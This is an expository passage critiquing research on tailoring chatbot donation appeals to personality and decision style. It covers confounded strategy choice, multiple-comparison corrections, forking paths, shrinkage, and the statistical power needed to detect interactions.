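Coding more conversations would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not fix a problem in the design. The researchers assigned roles at random, so persuaders who liked telling sad stories were no more likely to meet extraverts than introverts. But they did not assign strategies, so each persuader could choose what to say next after seeing the other person's replies.

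Wang and colleagues point out that donation information, their one significant strategy, could be associated with giving without causing it. Someone who has already decided to give may ask how to do it, and the persuader then explains that the money will come out of the task payment. In the coded conversations, donation information did tend to come late.

The same process can produce a false interaction. Imagine 100 extraverts and 100 introverts. Half of each group will donate and half will refuse, whatever anyone says, so emotional appeals have no effect. Extraverts show their feelings, so persuaders tell a sad story mostly to those who seem receptive, reaching 30 of the 50 willing extraverts but only 15 of the 50 unwilling ones. Introverts are harder to read, so persuaders tell the story to 20 willing introverts and 20 unwilling ones. Among extraverts, 67% of those who heard the story donate,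 compared with 36% of those who didn't. Among introverts, both figures are 50%. Emotional appeals would therefore seem to work on extraverts but not on introverts. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### What language models found in the full set of conversations

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used three language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns, a task the 2019 team had not finished. Their scheme had 41 strategies in 11 categories. The categories a persuader used explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated, measured by pseudo R². Adding measures of how positive and how interested the other person sounded raised this to about 8%.

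Two individual strategies were still associated with donation after a strict correction for the number of tests. Donations were less common in conversations where the persuader tried to induce guilt (33%, compared with 56% in the others) and more common where the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the donation (72%, compared with 52%). The guilt result held with each of the three models' labels. Wang and colleagues had counted guilt as a kind of emotional appeal, so their near-zero coefficient for emotional appeals may be an average across tactics that work quite differently.

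The timing of guilt appeals suggests that guilt is linked to fewer donations at least partly because persuaders try it on people who are already reluctant to give. When the first attempt at guilt came early in the conversation, 46% of people donated, compared with 34% when it came in the middle and 16% when it came late. Only the late figure differs significantly from the rate in conversations without guilt. Late guilt looks like a last resort with someone who has already refused. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that persuaders may likewise offer to match a donation only once the other person seems willing.

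The foot-in-the-door labels also raise doubts about the result for intuitive deciders. The human coders found 134 foot-in-the-door sentences in 300 conversations. The main language model found 45 such turns in all 1,017 conversations, about a tenth of what the human rate would predict. Some of the gap arises because the model gave each turn only one label, but the two schemes probably also define the term differently. A persuader who wanted to act on the result would first need to know which scheme to follow.

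Petrova and colleagues have released the coding that Wang and colleagues were waiting for. They did not test whether any strategy worked better for people with a particular trait or decision style, and those interactions remain unconfirmed.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked at traits in the same conversations. They used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations, to estimate how extraverted the listener seemed and which strategy the persuader was using. People who seemed more extraverted received more emotional appeals and fewer credibility appeals, and the researchers suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to emotional appeals.

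That conclusion doesn't follow, because the correlation is between extraversion and how often persuaders used emotional appeals, and does not include whether anyone donated. If anything, it is a reason to doubt the 2019 interaction, since it would appear if persuaders told more emotional stories to people who seemed outgoing. The correlation may also be an artefact, because an emotional conversation could raise both probes' estimates. Jaipersaud and colleagues say the findings should be "taken lightly", because extraversion is difficult to judge from text.

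### A chatbot that chose its questions at random

The remedy is to choose the strategy at random, which is easier with a chatbot than with a human persuader. For *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues, including several of the 2019 researchers, built a chatbot that asked 790 people to donate to the same charity from a $2 payment. The researchers randomized whether it began with personal questions, non-personal questions, both or neither, and whether it introduced itself as "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)".

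Of all participants, 45% donated. The type of question made no significant difference, though the groups asked no questions gave slightly more often. Labelling the chatbot as a bot did not make people less likely to think it was human. Of those who talked to "Jessie (bot)", 36% thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34% of those who talked to "Jessie".

People who thought Jessie was human had about 1.55 times the odds of donating, and personal questions seemed to work better on them. But the researchers randomised the label, not the belief, so the belief need not have caused the donation. Someone who enjoys a conversation may be more inclined both to think their partner is human and to donate.

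Shi and colleagues separately analysed the people who believed the label they saw, roughly half of the sample. In this group, the "(bot)" label was associated with fewer donations. Although the label was randomised, this comparison has the same weakness as before because it is between people with different beliefs. Everyone in the group who saw "Jessie" thought it was human, and everyone who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought it was a chatbot.

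Every participant in the experiment filled in the same survey as in 2019, which measured neuroticism, and the researchers chose at random who got personal questions. This design was nearly ideal for testing the earlier finding about neurotic people, but Shi and colleagues report no test of whether any trait changed the effect of the questions. They report that caring people were more likely to donate, as in 2019. They do not list agreeableness or rational style among the significant predictors, though this analysis used the smaller group of people who believed the label. They also found that more rational people were more likely to give the amount they had promised.

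They used the same appeals in the same order for everyone, starting with the charity's credibility and then moving on to emotional, logical and other appeals. They explained that the 2019 study "didn't find a significant interaction effect" between appeals and personalisation. This is much more sceptical than the interpretation in the 2019 study itself, and probably more sensible.

### Systems that infer personality during the conversation

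*Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues, 2022) uses the conversations to build a system that chooses its own replies. The system simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and picks the reply that seems to lead to the best outcome. Its measure of success combines the donation with other attributes, including both people's personality scores, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with donating.

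This uses personality, but not for tailoring. If agreeable people donate more, a conversation with an agreeable person gets a higher score whatever the persuader says, and the measure doesn't show which reply suits which person.

To test the system, Sanders and colleagues had a language model play both sides, continuing from the opening of real conversations. The simulated pledge rate rose from 38% to 47% when the persuader could look ahead. The researchers note that people may not respond as the model does. Pledges also overstate success, since many of the real participants broke theirs. The researchers had removed broken promises from the data before building the system.

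*Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to tailoring. Its system estimates the listener's Big Five scores after each exchange. A second model uses those scores to predict how the listener would react to a different reply, and a learning algorithm picks the reply with the highest expected donation. Donations came to $506.82 with this system, compared with $477.62 in the original conversations and $453.02 for a version without the personality estimates.

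The system's total, including the extra $29, is a prediction rather than money anyone gave. It comes from another model, trained on the original conversations to predict donations. A system that searches for the replies with the highest predicted donations will tend to find replies for which the model overestimates donations. The comparison suggests that personality estimates help the system raise predicted donations, but real donors might not react the same way.

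It is also unclear how far such estimates measure personality. In one conversation that Jaipersaud and colleagues examined, estimated neuroticism fell to the lowest possible value just as the person agreed to donate, and estimated agreeableness dropped sharply when the person asked for clarification. Lasting traits don't change from one message to the next, so the estimates probably track how the conversation is going. A persuader may find that useful, but responding to it differs from matching an argument to someone's character. Premise 1 requires a score that stays roughly the same whether or not the person is in a giving mood.

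More recent systems still rely on simulation. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) also generates alternative versions of the recorded conversations. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) adds a reward that discourages people from changing their minds after agreeing, which addresses broken promises. But language models play the people being persuaded, and the system has not yet been tested with real users.

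### Decision style since 2019

Decision style has received even less attention than personality. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied a chatbot's persuasion strategy and reported whether the effect depended on the user's decision style. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) examined how individual differences relate to people's reliance on a chatbot when making decisions, but the chatbot summarised the user's own notes and did not argue for anything. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) studied a chatbot that argued for a recommendation, but personalised it by personality, demographics and values.

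The direct evidence on matching strategies to decision style is therefore still the 20 coefficients from 2019, which are based on 252 people and on persuaders who chose their own strategies. Shi and colleagues' published data could provide a better test of the chatbot's opening questions without a new experiment, because the data include decision-style scores for people who were randomly assigned those questions. The data could not provide the same test for logical or emotional appeals, because the chatbot used those in the same order with everyone.

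## False positives when many traits are crossed with many strategies

Wang and colleagues found one significant result among 20 tests for decision style, which is what chance alone would produce on average. When there is no real effect, a p-value still falls below 0.05 one time in 20. That risk is tolerable in a single test, but the chance of at least one false positive grows with each test in a study that crosses many traits with many strategies. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem. It makes a large table of coefficients weak evidence for premise 2, that a trait changes how people respond to an argument.

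### How chance findings add up

Suppose a study runs *m* tests and none of the effects it looks for exists (all *m* null hypotheses are true). Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the study will produce 0.05 × *m* false positives on average, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^*m*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*m*.

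| Tests | False positives on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 130 | 6.5 | 99.9% |

The number of tests is the number of traits times the number of strategies. With ten strategies, a Big Five questionnaire that takes participants a few minutes adds 50 tests.

### Counting the asterisks

Wang and colleagues reported all their coefficients for decision style, the Big Five and moral foundations, including the nonsignificant ones, so readers can compare the number of significant results with the number expected by chance.

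| Characteristics crossed with ten strategies | Tests | Expected by chance | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decision styles | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Big Five traits | 50 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Six moral foundations | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 6.5 | 11 |

The total is not much above the average expected by chance. If the tests were independent and no interaction existed, 11 or more would be significant about 6% of the time. The Big Five results look stronger on their own, since six or more significant results out of 50 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, picking the best of three tables after seeing them is itself a multiple comparison.

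Subtracting the expected false positives from the 11 significant interactions gives an estimate of how many are real. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, use this calculation on a cancer drug trial. For the 11 interactions here, the estimate is 11 − 6.5 = 4.5 real ones, so more than half would be false positives, and the calculation doesn't show which ones.

The researchers' expectations don't help identify which significant interactions are real. The tables contain 30 interactions involving three of the four characteristics they expected to matter most. Two of the 30 are significant, and chance alone would produce 1.5 on average.

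These comparisons are rough because the tests are correlated. All of them use the same 252 people and the same donations, and many of the scores overlap, so one chance pattern in the data can produce several significant results. Three of the 11 significant results are for credibility appeals, all with negative coefficients. If a few reluctant people who scored high on several characteristics happened to hear a lot about the charity's reputation, they could have produced all three. In the extreme case where the 130 tests were 13 groups of ten identical tests, the average would still be 6.5 false positives, but about half of all studies would have none and the rest would have at least ten. The average is therefore a better guide than the 6% probability, because correlation between tests doesn't change it. Even the average assumes that the p-values are accurate, which is only approximately true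 in a sample of this size.

This count of tests may also be too low. Wang and colleagues say they analysed interactions between all strategies and personal backgrounds, but they published no table of interactions for the ten personal values. If they tested those too, they ran at least 230 tests, and chance would produce an average of at least 11.5 significant results.

None of the 130 interactions reported by Wang and colleagues has a p-value below 0.01, while the main effects of agreeableness and concern about harm on donating both have p-values below 0.001.

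### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

A researcher can correct for the number of tests by requiring smaller p-values. Suppose a study tests ten interactions and gets the p-values below, listed from smallest to largest. Without correction, the first six are significant. The other columns show the thresholds that three common methods set for each p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
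|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
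| Findings kept | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, here 0.005, as the threshold for every p-value. Only 0.001 and 0.004 are small enough. The method keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole set, at or below 5%. Pawitan and Sjölander give a short proof. If *k* of the *m* null hypotheses are true, each of those *k* has at most a 0.05/*m* chance of producing a false positive. The chance that any of them does is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*, which cannot exceed 0.05 because *k* is at most *m*. This proof also works for correlated tests, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that the method implicitly assumes independent tests.

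Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. It compares 0.001 with 0.05/10, then 0.004 with 0.05/9, then 0.012 with 0.05/8 (0.00625). The third p-value is above its threshold, so the method stops and counts neither that result nor any with a larger p-value as significant. Here it keeps the same two findings as Bonferroni, but if the second p-value had been 0.0054, only Holm would have kept it. Holm's method still limits the familywise error rate to at most 5%. Suppose *k* null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the first of them, at least *k* hypotheses remain to be tested, including that one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* true nulls has a p-value below that is at most 5%.

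The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying its rank by 0.05 and dividing by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold. Here that is the fourth, 0.019, which is below its threshold of 0.020. The fifth, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.025, and all the later ones are above theirs too. The method keeps the fourth finding and every one ranked before it, and would do so even if an earlier p-value were above its own threshold. For example, if the fourth p-value had been 0.021 and the fifth 0.024, the method would have kept all five findings, because the fifth would have been below its threshold.

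This method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results it declares significant. With the limit set at 5%, at most one finding in 20 is false on average across many studies. A single study may have a much higher share of false findings, and the finding at 0.019 is less secure than the one at 0.001. The original guarantee requires independent tests, but Gelman and colleagues note that later work extended it to some kinds of correlated tests.

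Holm's method suits a study whose readers will act on each result, such as a charity deciding whether to build a chatbot that profiles donors. It never keeps fewer findings than Bonferroni, whose main advantage is that readers can apply it in their heads. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for candidates that researchers will retest, where a few false leads do less harm than a missed discovery. Gelman and colleagues think the method makes most sense in fields like genetics, where researchers expect some real effects among thousands of zero effects, and less sense in social science.

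For the 130 interactions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/130, or about 0.0004. None comes close, since none is marked below 0.01. Holm starts from the same threshold, so it also keeps none. Benjamini–Hochberg could keep all 11 only if the largest of their p-values were below 11 × 0.05/130, or 0.0042, and they are all larger. Correcting each trait's ten tests separately would not make any of them significant either. The main effects of agreeableness and concern about harm remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 37 coefficients in their table.

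### Which tests belong together

To apply these corrections, a researcher has to decide which tests to count. For the one significant decision-style interaction, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 if the set contains the 20 decision-style tests and 0.0004 if it contains all 130. A researcher interested only in how intuitive deciders respond to small first requests could argue for 0.05. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that if the right set were all the tests in one paper, a researcher could avoid correction by splitting the results into several papers.

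Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug trial that compares patients on ten characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for a general measure of how well patients can function. A Bonferroni correction multiplies it by ten, giving 0.07, so none of the results is significant. But if the researchers had named that measure in advance as their main interest, the same p-value would need no correction. Pawitan and Sjölander then imagine a second team that asks for the data and is interested only in that measure. This team seems entitled to call the result significant, although the first team cannot.

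Intention matters in the example because a 5% error rate describes how often a procedure misleads people when they repeat it. A procedure that always tests one named measure misleads less often than one that reports the best of ten. But the intention has to exist before anyone sees the data, since a reader who becomes interested in intuitive deciders because of an asterisk has in effect chosen the best of 130.

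Shaffer notes in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that large social surveys measure thousands of variables and that controlling errors across every possible comparison is impractical. A sensible rule for tailoring studies is to correct for every test that would have led to the same kind of claim. If any one of the 130 interactions would have supported the claim that strategies should fit the person, the correction should cover all 130.

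### Tests that nobody ran

Counting the tests a researcher ran does not fully account for the risk of false positives if the choice of test depended on the data. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from running a single test but choosing it in a way that would have led to a different test if the data had looked different. The second practice is not fishing, but the p-value is still misleading because it assumes the researcher would have run the same test on any data.

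One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Kristina Durante and colleagues on the menstrual cycle and voting. The study reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative, the kind of crossover interaction that tailoring depends on. Gelman and Loken argue that the opposite pattern, or a shift in the same direction among all women, would also have fitted the theory. The researchers also had to decide how to classify women living with a partner, and they grouped them with the married women. The reported difference in voting intention was around 20 percentage points, which Gelman and Loken find implausible because polls suggest that very few people change their minds during a presidential campaign.

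Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found that the link between men's arm circumference and their opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among richer men. Arm circumference had no main effect. In the American sample, the interaction became significant only after they removed two questions that seemed not to work well in the United States. Removing the questions may have been right, but they decided to do it because of what they saw in the data.

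A tailoring study offers at least as many choices. Suppose a researcher believes emotional appeals work better on people who decide based on their feelings.

- **Trait:** a high intuitive score, a low rational score, high agreeableness, high neuroticism or low need for cognition could all represent such people.
- **Outcome:** the researcher could analyse whether people donate, how much they donate or how much they promise.
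- **Covariates:** the analysis could adjust for age and income, or not.
- **Cut-off:** it could use the full trait score, split people at the median, or compare the top and bottom thirds.
- **Subgroup:** it could include everyone, only women, or only people who had not heard of the charity.

These choices allow 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 270 analyses of one idea about one strategy. Many would give similar results, so the risk of a false positive is lower than with 270 independent tests, but a few choices are enough to raise it considerably. For example, if a sample is half men and half women, and a researcher would accept a significant interaction in the whole sample, among men only, or among women only, the chance of a false positive is about 11.5% instead of 5%. The published article might report only the significant result, such as an interaction among women, with a sensible explanation of why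 women respond differently.

Choices made while preparing the data can also lead to false positives. Mark Rubin describes a researcher who finds that self-esteem scores are skewed and transforms them before comparing men and women. The transformation makes the scores fit the test better, but choosing it after seeing the data raises the false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues also had skewed data, on donations, and analysed whether people gave instead of how much. That was reasonable, and they may have planned it, but a researcher who had seen clearer results for the amounts could have defended using those. The 130 tests in their tables are therefore a minimum count of the ways the data could have produced a finding.

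### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman and colleagues object to guarding against false positives because they doubt that any effect in social science is exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or mistaking a small effect for a large one. In tailoring, a persuader who gets the direction of a crossover wrong sends each group the argument that suits the other, and one who overestimates an interaction may tailor when a single message would work as well.

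Their alternative is a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when the estimate is noisier and when the true effects seem to vary less. In the simplest case, the interactions average zero and the adjusted estimate is the original multiplied by *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), where *t* is the standard deviation of the true interactions and *s* is the standard error of the original estimate, a measure of its noise.

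The interaction between emotional appeals and extraversion has a coefficient of 0.54. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 implies a standard error between about 0.21 and 0.28, so this example uses 0.25 for *s*. If true interactions typically differ from zero by about 0.15 (*t*), the multiplier is 0.26 and the coefficient shrinks to 0.14. An emotional appeal that seemed to raise an extravert's chance of donating from 50% to 63% would then raise it to about 54%, and the 95% interval for the coefficient would include zero. If *t* were 0.5, the coefficient would shrink only to 0.43. A multilevel model estimates *t* from the data, so the other 129 coefficients help determine how much this one shrinks.

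Gelman and colleagues tested a multilevel model against ordinary significance tests on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They gave the schools slightly different true effects and compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulated studies. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, but only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign, when guessing would get 50%. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the studies, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, the share with the right sign was 86% for ordinary tests and 96% for the multilevel model.

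Shrinkage has a clear advantage over Bonferroni for tailoring, because a persuader needs to know how large an interaction is as well as whether it exists. Under Bonferroni's corrected threshold, the estimate is not significant, but it stays at 0.54. Shrinkage gives a more realistic estimate, which the persuader can use to work out whether any group would do better with a different message.

Shrinkage depends on the model, as Gelman and colleagues acknowledge. Treating all 130 interactions as similar could shrink one large real effect too far if the rest are close to zero, though a model can allow for occasional large effects. Shrinkage also cannot account for comparisons the researcher leaves out, or for persuaders choosing their strategies after seeing how the other person responds.

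Gelman and colleagues accept that a conventional correction can be reasonable when the true effects are close to zero. Their example is a claim that very attractive parents have more daughters, which had a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and note that real differences in sex ratios are usually below one percentage point. Interactions between personality and persuasion strategy may be similarly small, in which case shrinkage and Bonferroni would lead to similarly cautious conclusions.

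In the blog post *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, Gelman (2014) notes the contrast between his two papers and says he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. The papers' positions are compatible, since a multilevel model deals with comparisons that the researcher includes, and forking paths concern those the researcher never reports.

### The case for not correcting

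In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) rejects routine correction, arguing that reducing false positives increases the number of real effects researchers miss. He adds that correcting means treating chance as the first explanation to consider for any pattern, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He concludes that researchers should follow up surprising results even though some will turn out to be wrong.

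Rothman is wrong that the Bonferroni correction requires every null hypothesis to be true. As Andrew Frane points out in reply, it controls the familywise error rate even if only some of them are. But the correction can miss real effects, as Rothman says, and 0.0004 is a very demanding threshold for a study of 252 people. If researchers had to meet it before mentioning an interaction, they would leave out almost all interactions, including real ones.

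Pawitan and Sjölander describe how, from the 1980s to the early 2000s, geneticists tested individual genes they suspected of causing complex diseases, and few of the findings replicated. When later studies began testing about a million genetic variants at once, the field adopted a significance threshold of 0.00000005. Geneticists accepted missing many real effects because they had wasted so much effort on false ones. Research on tailoring resembles the earlier period because it has many plausible pairs of trait and strategy and few attempts to replicate results.

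Rothman's policy would work well for the Persuasion for Good data if everyone treated the 11 interactions as leads for further study, but it becomes a problem when someone builds a system on them. Wang and colleagues urged caution but also recommended using emotional appeals more with extraverts. A designer who reads only that recommendation has no reason to suspect that a study with no real interactions would have produced about six or seven apparent ones by chance.

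### Better ways to look for an interaction

The simplest remedy is to test one interaction and preregister it, which means publicly recording the prediction and the analysis before collecting data. The preregistration should specify the trait and its questionnaire, the two messages, the outcome, the rules for excluding participants, any covariates, and which group is expected to respond better to which message. With a single test, the significance threshold can stay at 0.05, and a significant result in the predicted direction would support premise 3 as well as premise 2.

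When a study has several outcomes, MPOG (2025), a surgery and anaesthesia research group, suggests choosing a primary outcome or combining the outcomes into an overall measure. If correction is still necessary, it suggests using a method such as Benjamini–Hochberg. A fundraising study could make the donation the primary outcome and treat promises and ratings as secondary.

A researcher who preregisters only one comparison may choose the wrong one. Gelman (2018) writes in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* that this approach is not his preferred solution. A researcher can instead preregister a larger analysis, such as a multilevel model of every interaction, which limits the forking paths without discarding most of the data.

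A joint test checks whether any traits and strategies interact. The researcher fits one model with only the main effects of traits and strategies, and another that adds every interaction. If all the interactions are zero, twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods (a measure of fit) should follow a chi-squared distribution. With 20 interaction terms, that number then averages 20 and exceeds 31.4 only 5% of the time. The test gives a single p-value, however many interactions the model contains.

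The joint test works best when many interactions are moderately large. It can miss a single real interaction among 20. An interaction that on average produces a test statistic of 3, far above the usual cut-off of 1.96, raises the expected joint statistic only from 20 to about 29, which is below the joint test's cut-off of 31.4. The test also needs a sample large enough for the model. Adding 130 interactions to a model fitted to 252 people would give unreliable results, although 20 might be manageable with a larger sample.

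Held-out data allow a researcher to explore freely and then check the results. The researcher splits the sample at random, searches one part for interactions, and tests only the promising ones in the other. If all 130 null hypotheses are true, the search will produce 6.5 false leads on average. Testing those at 0.05 in the second part leaves about 0.3, and requiring the same direction as before leaves about 0.16. However, each part has fewer people than the full sample, which makes real interactions harder to detect.

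The Persuasion for Good conversations can be split this way now that Petrova and colleagues have labelled the 717 that Wang and colleagues left uncoded. After matching the two coding schemes and excluding people who also appear in the conversations Wang and colleagues coded, researchers could test the 11 significant interactions in those 717, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/11, or 0.0045. Interactions that failed this test would look more like chance, while those that passed would still need an experiment that assigns strategies at random, because persuaders chose their own strategies in both sets of conversations.

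## Why real trait effects are hard to detect

Stricter thresholds protect a study against false positives, but they also make it more likely to miss a real interaction. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one in five real effects of that size. Even without correction for multiple tests, detecting an interaction with 80% power usually takes a far larger sample than detecting a main effect.

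### The rule of 16

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for how much larger the sample must be. Suppose an experiment has *N* participants, half introverts and half extraverts. A random half of each group gets argument A, and the rest get argument B. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among people in the same group who get the same argument.

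The main effect is the average outcome with A minus the average outcome with B. Each average comes from *N*/2 people and has a variance of σ²/(*N*/2). The variance of the difference is the sum of these two variances, so the standard error of the main effect is √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction is the advantage of A among extraverts minus its advantage among introverts. That calculation uses four averages, each from *N*/4 people, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*, twice the standard error of A's overall advantage.

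Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the standard error has to be halved again, which takes 16 times as many people in total.

The assumption about size makes a big difference. Gelman works through the first three cases below in a 2023 post explaining the rule. The last row adds a crossover.

| Advantage of A, introverts | Advantage of A, extraverts | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to main effect |
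|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| −10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 times |

With two equal groups, a crossover interaction is always more than twice the size of the main effect, so detecting it takes a smaller sample than detecting the main effect. But the main effect here is the average difference in persuasiveness between two arguments, and a persuader who is torn between two arguments probably has two that work about equally well. The interaction can then be many times larger than the main effect and still be tiny, so the sample a tailoring study needs depends on the interaction's absolute size.

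### What a sample of 252 can detect

An estimate is significant at the usual threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it, because estimates vary from sample to sample. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

Suppose A beats B by 0.1 standard deviations on average. Detecting that difference requires about 3,100 people (0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√*N*). Detecting an interaction half as large requires about 50,000 (0.05 = 2.8 × 4/√*N*). The table applies the same formula to other interactions and to the 252 people in the analysis by Wang and colleagues.

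| True interaction (standard deviations) | People needed for 80% power | Power with 252 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 3,100 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 260 | 79% |

A study of 252 people can reliably detect an interaction only if it is roughly 0.7 standard deviations or larger. For a yes-or-no donation, that is about 35 percentage points. For example, an emotional appeal would have to raise the donation rate by 17 or 18 points among extraverts and lower it by as much among introverts. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes two evenly split groups and a continuous outcome. Wang and colleagues used graded trait scores, a yes-or-no outcome and strategies that some persuaders used much more than others.

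Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 for matching messages to characteristics of the person, or about 0.35 standard deviations. If all those studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones, that difference is half the interaction. The interaction would then be about 0.7, and 252 people would be just enough to detect it. On the same assumption, the correlations of 0.06 to 0.10 in earlier meta-analyses correspond to interactions of about 0.24 to 0.40, which would take roughly 800 to 2,200 people to detect. Interactions with the Big Five may be smaller than either estimate, since the larger average comes mostly from matching to motives and values.

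Psychology studies often have low power to detect interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examines 159 studies from influential journals and estimates their median power to detect an interaction of typical size at 18%.

Researchers can raise power without recruiting more people. The most obvious way is to use the full trait score instead of splitting people at the median. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes linearly with the trait, a median split loses as much information as discarding 36% of the participants. In simulations reported in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, preregistering a one-tailed test raised power by 21%, and a mixed design raised it by 75%. In a mixed design for tailoring, each person would respond to both messages, as in the study of phone advertisements by Hirsh and colleagues, so that differences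 in how much people like advertisements in general cancel out. This works less well for donation requests, because refusing one chatbot affects how someone responds to the next.

### What a noisy questionnaire costs

These sample sizes apply only if the researcher measures the trait perfectly. But a questionnaire score reflects both real differences between people and noise, such as a passing mood or a misread item. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the real differences. When it is low, some people who score high on extraversion are not especially extraverted, so high and low scorers respond to an argument more similarly than true extraverts and introverts would.

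If a questionnaire has reliability *r*, the standardised slope (the change in response for each standard deviation of the score) shrinks to √*r* of its true value. At a reliability of 0.6, that is 77%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the slope, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.6, an increase of about two thirds. A study that would need 3,100 people with a perfectly reliable questionnaire would need about 5,200.

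If the reliability of the ten-item TIPI is judged by its average retest correlation of 0.74, a study using it needs 35% more people than one using a perfectly reliable measure to detect the same effect. If it is judged by the average alpha of 0.53, the study needs 89% more. The retest figure is probably fairer, because Gosling and colleagues chose items that were not meant to agree closely.

The strategy variable can be unreliable too. In a comment on Gelman's 2023 post, W. W. Wittmann argues that even a factor of 16 is too optimistic, because experimenters rarely check how far participants complied with the treatment, and the errors in the two variables compound when a model multiplies them to form an interaction. Coders labelled the strategies in the Persuasion for Good conversations. If those labels had a reliability of 0.7 and the trait scores 0.6, and the two were unrelated, their product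 would have a reliability of 0.42, and the required sample would be 2.4 times as large as with perfect measurement. A chatbot that sends a fixed message avoids the labelling error, though people may still skim the message.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

When an underpowered study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is almost certainly too large. Gelman considers a study that has 80% power to detect the main effect, where the true interaction is half as large. That interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the study has 10% power to detect it. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so random error has to nearly triple it. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

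With 252 people, the standard error of an interaction is about 0.25 standard deviations, so an estimate must be at least 0.49 in either direction to be significant. If the true interaction is 0.1, every significant estimate is at least 4.9 times the true size, and about 14% of them have the wrong sign. If the true interaction is 0.05, about 28% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

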